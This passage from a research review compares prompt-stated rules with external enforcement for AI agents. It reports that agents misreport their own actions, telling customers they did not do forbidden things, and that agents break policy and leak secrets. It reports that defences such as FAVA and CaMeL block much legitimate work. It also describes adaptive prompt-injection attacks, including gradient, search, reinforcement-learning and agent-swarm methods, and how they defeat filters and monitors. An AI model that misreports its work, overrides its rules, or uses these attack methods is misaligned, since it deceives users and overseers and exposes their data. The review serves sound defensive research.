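A more precise method would drop the labels of text that didn't influence the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call. With a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a necessary one in 3.9% of episodes. None of 34 attack calls got past a policy like the one in FIDES. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and because the method sometimes drops necessary labels, it can't offer the guarantee that made labels attractive.

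*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) addresses the opposite mistake, missing an influence because the agent has rewritten the text or acted on it indirectly. Its tracker compares meaning as well as wording. On 400 scenarios it scored 0.928 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, while FIDES scored 0.522. The researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow their tracker targets, so the comparison favours it.

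Labels can also be missing from the start, since many tools don't supply any. *APPA* (2026) doesn't immediately block intermediate steps that handle unlabelled data.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Sometimes the correct label for a file is uncertain. A classifier might estimate a 45% chance that it contains confidential data. If the system rounds that to "not confidential", it loses information, and several such files together could be quite risky.

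*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities and computes an upper limit on the chance of a violation. In its example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to a vendor. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

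If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data remains from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. The risk from A could then be as high as 0.1, the smaller of the two probabilities. In the worst case, the leaks from A and B also never coincide, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any transfer with a risk of 0.3 or more would allow this transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second.

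The exact worst case takes too long to compute for complicated runs, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates it. On a set of shell-command tasks with a 20% risk limit, their method blocked every action over the limit and no others. Assuming independence caught 60% of the actions over the limit, and rounding each probability to yes or no caught 72%. Each check took 221 milliseconds on average.

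The test used randomly generated classifier probabilities and took the exact worst case as the right answer, so it shows that the approximation is accurate on small problems but doesn't show that it prevents real leaks. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the classifier and the redaction tool fail, which is doubtful if attackers can write the text these tools read. Over-tainting can also return in numerical form, because the upper limit can drift towards 100% over long runs even if every individual risk is small.

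### Permission graphs

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks labels together with other conditions in a permission graph. The graph's nodes represent items such as files, tool calls and destinations, and its edges show how data moves and which steps depend on others. A label such as "secret" spreads along the edges unless an approved tool removes it. Before each consequential action, an SMT solver (the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies) looks for a forbidden path, for example from the price list through a summary to an outside address. The graph can also hold conditions such as "commit code only after the tests pass".

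A language model extracts the graph's contents from the task and the policy. The solver's guarantee covers the graph but not the extraction, so a rule that the model fails to extract is not enforced. The initial extraction took 18.9 seconds on average, and each later check took about a millisecond.

FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. It blocked 98.9% of the violations but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless actions. About 80% of the cases were violations, so blocking everything would have scored about 80%. On one of the four datasets, a keyword filter blocked everything and matched FAVA's score of 84.4%.

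Most of the harmless actions that FAVA allowed came from a dataset that supplied evidence about what the agent had done. On the two datasets of mostly ordinary written tasks, it allowed 3 of 72 harmless actions. Zhang and colleagues chose to block anything that remained sensitive or ambiguous, but a company could hardly use an agent that refused so much legitimate work.

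## Experiments that compare prompts with external enforcement

Most evaluations of external checks compare them with an undefended agent. A company choosing between stating a rule in the prompt and enforcing it in code needs a comparison that keeps the model, the tasks and the rule the same and changes only where the rule is placed. Few studies come close to this. Usually the monitor also has information that the agent lacks, or the prompt contains a different rule or none.

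### FORGE's event graph

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a reference monitor that they compared with prompts in four evaluations. (They posted a first version in February 2026 under the name PCAS and reported a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The results here come from the October version.)

FORGE records each run as an event graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Like FIDES, FORGE is cautious and links each output to every message in the prompt. In the vendor example, the graph would grow as follows:

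1. The employee asks for a summary of the vendor's document.
2. The agent reads the document, which FORGE marks as untrusted input.
3. The misled agent reads the price list, which FORGE marks as sensitive input.
4. The agent proposes an email to the stranger. Paths now lead to this email from both files.

The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a database query language. In the rules below, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and".

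```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Taint therefore passes through any number of steps, and secrecy spreads in the same way. The last rule denies any action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted and secret input.

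The email to the stranger meets all three conditions. The email to Dana isn't external, so FORGE allows it. But once the agent opens the price list, over-tainting blocks every external email for the rest of the session.

FIDES could enforce a similar rule with labels. The graph can also express rules about order, and it covers several agents at once. In one demonstration, a coding agent couldn't publish its changes until a security scan had covered every edit, so a scan run before editing didn't count. The median check takes less than a millisecond. FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph includes every relevant influence.

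### An anti-exfiltration prompt

In the first evaluation, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini could read classified files and send email. A user asked it to summarise a document containing a static injection, a request for secret merger plans disguised as an official audit. With an instruction in its prompt not to leak data, the agent sent the plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, whether FORGE enforced the rule above or either of two versions of a policy based on security clearances. The agent completed a harmless email task in every trial of every version.

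Five trials of one attack can't give a precise failure rate for the prompt. The true rate for this attack could be as low as about 50%, and other attacks or prompts could give very different results. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably resist more often. The small sample matters less for the monitor. Under the rule above, FORGE blocked all six of the agent's attempts to send an external email, as the rule requires whenever the graph is correct.

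### Customer service with the policy in both arms

The second evaluation is the best controlled of the four. It uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a long written policy. Palumbo and colleagues kept that policy in the prompt in both arms and added FORGE to one, with Datalog rules they had written from the same text. Each model attempted all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks four times per arm. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent completed the task.

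| Model | Airline, prompt only | Airline, prompt and FORGE | Retail, prompt only | Retail, prompt and FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Average | 74.7 | 81.5 | 86.3 | 87.4 |

Blocking an agent can help it succeed because a wrongful cancellation or refund changes the airline's records, which fails the task. When FORGE blocks the call and explains why, the agent can still take the correct action. In the 33 airline combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked at least one call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117 combinations, success was 84.8% in both arms. This is good evidence that the blocks caused the improvement.

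The written policy tells agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog version left this rule out, which makes it an accidental control. Without FORGE, agents broke the rule in 34.5% of airline turns that included tool calls, compared with 34.0% with FORGE. So FORGE didn't make agents more obedient in general.

Task success is an imperfect measure of compliance because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the records. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

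Only the FORGE arm reminded the agent of the relevant rule just as it was about to break it, so some of the benefit may come from the reminder rather than from enforcement. *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests whether agents follow required procedures, gives some support for this. Blocking a call and returning a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, while forcing the agent to stop was the worst setting for four of them.

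Palumbo and colleagues wrote the rules themselves for a benchmark whose tasks they could study, so a company's first attempt might do worse. They also had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times, and tested each translation in 15 trials on three tasks. Every trial with the handwritten rules succeeded, while the translations averaged 89% success and the worst averaged 67%. Most failures came from translations that blocked legitimate cancellations, mainly because they required all customers to give a reason covered by the travel insurance, even those entitled to cancel on other grounds.

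A different set of rules can also lower success on the same benchmark. With the guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026), success rose by 2.4 points on the airline tasks but fell by 7.9 points on the retail tasks.

### Drug data that needed approval

The third evaluation by Palumbo and colleagues used MALADE, a team of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. One of its agents fetches drug labels from a US Food and Drug Administration database. The policy required that agent to get approval through a separate tool in each new session, and the user to have permission. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials and broke the policy in every trial. With FORGE, they made none. The agents answered correctly in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, but the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

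Palumbo and colleagues say the agents without FORGE had prompt-based instructions, but don't quote any about approval. With FORGE, each error message included instructions to keep calling a specific tool until the agent got approval. If the other agents didn't have equally clear directions, the result mostly shows that agents skip a step nobody clearly explained. The result also shows that a blocked agent can recover and finish its work.

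### AgentDojo and the price of fewer attacks

The fourth evaluation tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo with a static attack and one attempt per case. Every version in the table repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The figures are percentages averaged over five complete runs of the benchmark.

| Added defence | Attack success | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
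|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| Tool filter | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FORGE, FIDES-style policy | 0.6 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

The FIDES-style policy judges an action by everything the agent has read, while the provenance policy examines each argument of a call. Under the provenance policy, if the employee's request names Dana, the agent can still email her after reading a hostile document, because her address came from the employee. The employee must also have requested that kind of action, such as a deletion. If the employee asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file and compares it with the agent's choice.

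This finer check almost doubled utility compared with the FIDES-style policy, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because Palumbo and colleagues ran the policy on AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without hiding untrusted text. Hiding that text had preserved some utility in Costa and colleagues' tests.

With the simple tool filter, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools that the task needs, and the agent can use only those. The filter stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It lowered utility by 10 points when there was no attack, compared with 21 for the provenance policy. A company that can tolerate a few more successful attacks might reasonably prefer the filter.

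AgentDojo also counts some blocked attempts as successes. Excluding these attempts, the provenance policy's attack success rate falls to 0.2%. In all the remaining successes, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply, which FORGE doesn't check.

Repeating the user's request is a useful defence, but it doesn't specify which recipients or actions are off limits. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a rule. Nobody tested the same provenance rule as a sentence in the prompt, so these results don't show that a rule works better outside it.

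### When the agent lacks the facts

Agents can also break rules because they lack a relevant fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a benchmark with no attacker. In one task, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to managers and human resources staff, but nothing the agent can see indicates this.

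The benchmark has 60 risky tasks like this one and 60 harmless ones. Wu and Gong ran five models with a prompt that told them to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, then repeated the runs with the organisation's general rules added. They also built Sentinel, an external checker with a database of every contact, document and project, including the restrictions hidden from the agent. Sentinel applies each proposed action to a copy of this database and checks whether the result breaks any of seven rules.

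The table shows how often each model broke a rule in the risky tasks. The last column gives the share of violations that Sentinel failed to block in the runs without a policy.

| Model | No policy | Policy in prompt | Missed by Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 30.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 98.3% | 85.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
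| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 31.7% | 11.9% |

Across all models, the written policy reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7%. That is a large effect given that the agents still couldn't see which files were restricted. They may just have become more cautious. Wu and Gong don't report how often the policy made agents refuse the harmless requests, so it is hard to judge how much less useful this caution made them.

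Sentinel classified 93% of the runs correctly and wrongly blocked five. It missed 37 of 304 violations, though in ten of these it asked for clarification, which might have prevented the violation in practice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of violations Sentinel missed was about the same as the share of risky tasks in which the model broke a rule when the policy was in its prompt.

The comparison mainly measures the value of the hidden facts. An agent that could look up the restriction on the Team Reference Sheet might have followed the written policy much more often, but Wu and Gong didn't test this. They did test Sentinel with fewer facts, and when they removed a random half of its database entries, the share of designed violations it caught fell from 100% to 52% on average.

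Sentinel also had an advantage because its seven rules covered the eight kinds of violation in its designers' own benchmark. It checked completed runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have found a permitted way to finish the task after a block.

A company may still have good reasons to put such facts in a checker, since it might not want to expose every employee's access rights to an agent, and a large database won't fit in a prompt. But the advantage then comes from the checker's extra information as well as from where it runs.

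### The same prompt with and without a gateway

A later study by Redpanda, the vendor behind the wealth management demonstration, comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. One group of agents had no rules about data, a second had six rules in the prompt, and a third had the same six rules plus a gateway that could block calls, remove protected fields from results and mask passwords. The figures are percentages of trials.

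| Outcome | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt, and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Agent fulfilled the request | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |

The main measure counts a trial as a failure if any of the first three outcomes occurs. By that measure, the gateway reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. In most of the failures, protected data reached the agent. A prompt can do little to prevent this, because the agent often can't know that a record contains a password until it opens the record. The prompt did prevent most of the failures that appeared in the agent's answers, and the gateway prevented most of the rest. The gateway had a clearer advantage in preventing forbidden changes, which the prompt reduced only slightly.

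Millstone and colleagues also tested the gateway without the written rules, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate was 59.5% with neither defence, 61.9% with the rules alone, 1.0% with the gateway alone and 0.0% with both. The written rules made little difference to this measure, with or without the gateway.

The policy itself accounts for some of the drop in fulfilled requests. In 12 of the 71 tasks, it required the gateway to deny the request or hold it for approval, so the agent could not fulfil it. On the five tasks that needed no intervention, agents with the gateway fulfilled 90.0% of requests, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

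The conditions still differed in more than the channel. The gateway's configuration marked which fields were sensitive, while the agents had to judge this from six written rules. Redpanda's researchers also wrote the tasks, the prompt and the gateway's policy. The gateway couldn't stop agents from guessing protected data. In four answers, the agent gave a protected email address it had never received, which it had worked out from the person's name and the company's usual format.

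### A prompt that did as well as a monitor

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of prompts. An agent had to get a confidential file processed, either by a specialist in its own organisation or by a more rewarding specialist outside it. Sending the file outside required approval or authorised removal of its confidential content. Four models each ran 96 scenarios under six conditions, none of which included a hostile instruction.

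| Condition | Violations in 384 runs | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short rule in prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed rule in prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and original permission in prompt | 7 | 93.5% |
| Monitor that trusts the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Monitor that trusts the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The detailed rule stated that converting or relabelling a file doesn't remove its restrictions. With this rule in the prompt, the agents never tried to send the file improperly. The better monitor also allowed no violations, but agents attempted them in 51 runs. In 44 of those runs, they completed the task properly after being blocked.

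The weaker monitor failed because it relied on a file label that an agent could change. In some scenarios, relabelling the file made it look unrestricted, so the monitor let it through. All 22 violations happened this way, 18 of them with DeepSeek V3.2. A clear sentence in the prompt was therefore safer than this badly designed check in code.

Even so, the better monitor's result justifies more confidence than the detailed prompt's, because its design rules out violations as long as its record of permissions is correct. With no violations in 384 runs, the true rate with the detailed prompt could still be close to 1%, which would matter to an agent that handles thousands of files. When the agents received the original permission as well as the detailed rule, they committed seven violations, so a small change in wording can apparently undo the result. Abdullah X also cautions that the experiment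 can't rank prompts and monitors in general, because the conditions differ in what the agents know as well as in what enforces the rule.

### When another model does the checking

External enforcement is less effective when the checker is a language model. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) gave four open-weight models the same 1,746-word manual for a simulated bank. In one arm, a second copy of the model also read the manual and reviewed every message and every action that would change something. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of runs. Failures to take a required action didn't increase, but the agents used about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

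The reviewer did not improve accuracy on cases involving the 14-day period in which customers can withdraw from a loan. Agents handled 66.7% of these cases correctly with or without it, probably because both copies of the model made the same mistakes in counting days. A few lines of ordinary code could count the days correctly.

In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a specially trained external reviewer did somewhat better than a policy in the prompt. Agents made forbidden calls in over 98% of the risky cases with no policy and in 13% to 15% with the policy in the prompt. The reviewer let through about 8%. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewer judged a fixed set of proposed calls, while the agents with the policy could revise their plans.

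Huyut also found the mismatch between words and actions that Cartagena and Teixeira measured. In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action when it had.

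## How each defence holds against attackers who adapt to it

Most of the attacks in the comparisons so far were static, but a real attacker who fails can try again. A filter that has learned to recognise a benchmark's standard injection will score well on that benchmark, even if a reworded version gets through every time. A weak defence can also look good because the model already resists the attack. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence they added appeared to work.

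### How adaptive attacks work

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it comes to the goal, keeps the best candidates and uses them to write the next ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four versions of this loop:

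- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal calculations to find changes of wording that make the attacker's goal more likely. They need access to the weights. The standard method makes 256,000 queries to optimise a passage of just 20 tokens.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts. Here it had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- **Search** has one language model rewrite the most promising candidates while another scores them. The limit was 800 queries per case.
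- **Human red-teaming** relies on people. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work and deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. This is a good test of whether an attacker can break a defence, but weaker evidence of whether an ordinary criminal would make the effort.

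### Twelve defences, retested

Most of the twelve defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

The table covers the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues added to ordinary models and tested on AgentDojo with the search attack. Spotlighting and sandwiching change the prompt, and the next four are filters. MELON, which relies on a secret, runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear, it attributes them to an injection. The attack figures are percentages of 80 cases, and utility is measured on all AgentDojo tasks with no attack.

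| Added defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74.2 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75.3 |
| Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73.2 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39.2 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72.2 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39.2 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 58.8 |
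| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 57.7 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack worked in 75% of cases when there was no defence, so the static attack's failure was almost no evidence of how safe the model was.

On Gemini, the prompting defences barely slowed the attacker. The median successful attack took 14 queries against spotlighting and 13 with no defence. Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini more, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise the success rate there too. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence.

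Keeping MELON secret gave limited protection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

The trained defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. The training did make attacks harder, as the median successful attack took 37 queries, compared with 14 for the Llama model it is based on. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a system prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks.

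The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats it as a sign of injection if the model fails. The attacker evaded this check every time and still made the agent do a different task.

Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defences to early work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. Generating new attacks against the model during training did help in image recognition, and Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini-R this way.

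None of the twelve defences puts a fixed limit on the agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL, the tool filter and similar designs because these choose the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack would inevitably fail in most of the chosen cases. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, trained models and filters, but it doesn't show how external enforcement compares.

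### Gradient attacks on StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign have also been tested against attackers with full access to the model. Narisetty and colleagues summarise tests in which Jia and colleagues adapted a gradient attack to each defence. On one benchmark, the attack succeeded about 100% of the time against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign. On another, it succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against StruQ and 46% against SecAlign. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya and colleagues designed an attack around the models' architecture. It broke both defences and a successor, with maximum success rates of 85% to 95% on prompts that weren't used to optimise it.

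SecAlign was harder to break than StruQ in Jia and colleagues' tests, which fits the earlier results for preference training. An attacker can't run a gradient attack directly on a closed model, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found gradient attacks less effective on larger and newer models. But a company that deploys an open-weight model has to assume that attackers have the weights too.

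### How success grows with attempts

Most attempts fail even against defences that are eventually broken. In one scenario of the human competition, only 0.3% of submissions got past MELON on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attack tried. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. The group had an advantage, since up to 500 people worked separately on a scenario that the search tried once.

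In Anthropic's older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attack tool made by the security company Gray Swan had a 4.7% success rate with one attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would reach 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The observed rates were only 33.6% and 63.0%, which suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others. After the attacker has succeeded on the easy cases, further attempts mostly go to cases where the attacker has little chance.

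All three figures are almost exactly what we would expect if 37% of cases were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, which would give rates of 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%. Other patterns would fit too, and a case that survives a hundred attempts may not survive a thousand. The figures could also be lower if similar attempts tend to fail together. Either way, an average of 4.7% should not reassure a company much, because its agent may be one of the cases that a persistent attacker can nearly always break.

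### A stronger attacker in 2026

By autumn 2026, newer models had become very good at resisting known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's October safety report, in which fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was solved.

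The attacker is a group of sixteen agents in eight teams. Each agent can test twenty injections per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The agents start with strategies that worked on an older model, share notes, and can see each other's best attempts.

In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. An attack succeeds only if the call's arguments are almost exactly right. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded.

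| Model under attack | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the others, but it still failed in a third of the scenarios. It had failed in 13% after 150 queries, which would imply about 26% after 320 if the attempts were independent. The faster increase may mean that the agents were learning from each other, although with 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

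A robustness figure also depends heavily on the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, none of them broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so a test using only those attackers would have given it a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any starting strategies, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios, rising to 95% when it could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. The attackers in the table used a fixed collection of strategies, so the table probably understates what a persistent attacker could do.

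Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker mostly harmless goals to test whether a model follows stray instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. However, a model that would record a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to send a password to a stranger. The researchers reply that an attacker could build a harmful action out of several harmless steps.

For the results in the table, Google's models ran without their usual filters and other protections outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues left those protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash in a separate test on 80 AgentDojo cases. An attacker running on GLM-5.3, with 25 queries per case, succeeded in six of them (7.5%), compared with 99% in the table. But the attacker was also weaker, the budget was smaller and the goals were harmful, so the test doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

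### Progent under an adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could adapt to Progent. Progent checks tool calls with ordinary code, so they targeted the language model that writes the policy. Their injection presented the hostile action as a routine step that had already been approved. They hoped the model would add it to the policy.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, served as the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. Narisetty and colleagues ran eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, with every injection goal, and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives attack success rates with one attempt per case, and utility under attack.

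| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks by about five-sixths, and the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording meant to fool the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which would have tested this explanation.

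The attack also used a single handwritten template, whereas the searches that beat the filters revised their text dozens of times. It barely counts as adaptive by the standards of Nasr and colleagues. The repeated runs used the same tasks, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't show that it would hold for other tasks or attacks. The office environment provides no evidence about Progent, because the undefended agent never carried out an injection there.

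Narisetty and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result, though they openly acknowledge most of these limits. Progent's developers had reported rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o, so the two results agree.

Progent also reduced utility, by 18 points under the standard attack, and the defended runs needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task.

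Ma and colleagues ran a somewhat stronger test on four external defences, giving the attacker six rounds to revise each injection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent. Five of the defences had nearly stopped the static attack, and the adaptive attack weakened all of them except Progent.

The adaptive attack weakened DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan based on the user's request but uses a language model to judge whether new instructions conflict with the task. The attack's success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues found that defences with a learned component like this were generally easier to bypass. ROPE, by contrast, accepts a sensitive value only if it came from the user. They argue that rewording can't defeat ROPE or CaMeL as long as the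 two systems' policies are correct.

The external defences also held up better when the user's request was vague. For requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", the adaptive attack beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the request spelled out every detail. An injection can pass as an ordinary item on the list, so a filter that looks for commands has little to detect. The attack beat Progent, DRIFT and ROPE at most 11% of the time for every kind of request. But Progent and DRIFT often achieved this by limiting the agent to read-only tools, which presumably stopped it from doing much of what was on the list.

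### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested that drawback in *AgentDyn*. They point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, which favours defences that fix the plan at the start. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as one on a checkout page to fetch a security code from the user's email. The defence has to let the agent follow that instruction while still blocking the attacker's.

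The table gives results for agents running GPT-4o. The attack was static, with one attempt per case.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it writes its program before it knows what the task will require. Progent can change its policy as it goes, but with more than thirty tools to choose from, its policy writer granted too little access. These mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful action. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence.

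These results probably understate how well systems that can ask for permission work. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents otherwise stopped to ask. This is a fair test of an agent working unattended, but in an office the employee could approve the security code in a few seconds.

Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%, and Li and colleagues call it a more practical choice. That advice doesn't account for Nasr and colleagues' search, which had a 96% success rate against the same model.

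Progent's security has been fairly consistent across these studies, with average attack success below 8% for every model tested, but its effect on utility has varied widely. Ma and colleagues measured a utility loss of at most 7 points on AgentDojo, while Li and colleagues measured one of about 47 points with GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also wrote their own adaptive attacks for undefended models. These succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 75% on the same model. Both attacks are called "adaptive", but they differ in benchmark and effort, so the label means little without the method and the number of attempts.

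### A proof that guardrails must fail

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the proof were right, it would also apply to external enforcement, because the paper presenting it counts policy engines and approval steps as guardrails.

The proof is by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power, and a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts. A checker C examines a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p really proves T. The main theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

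C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

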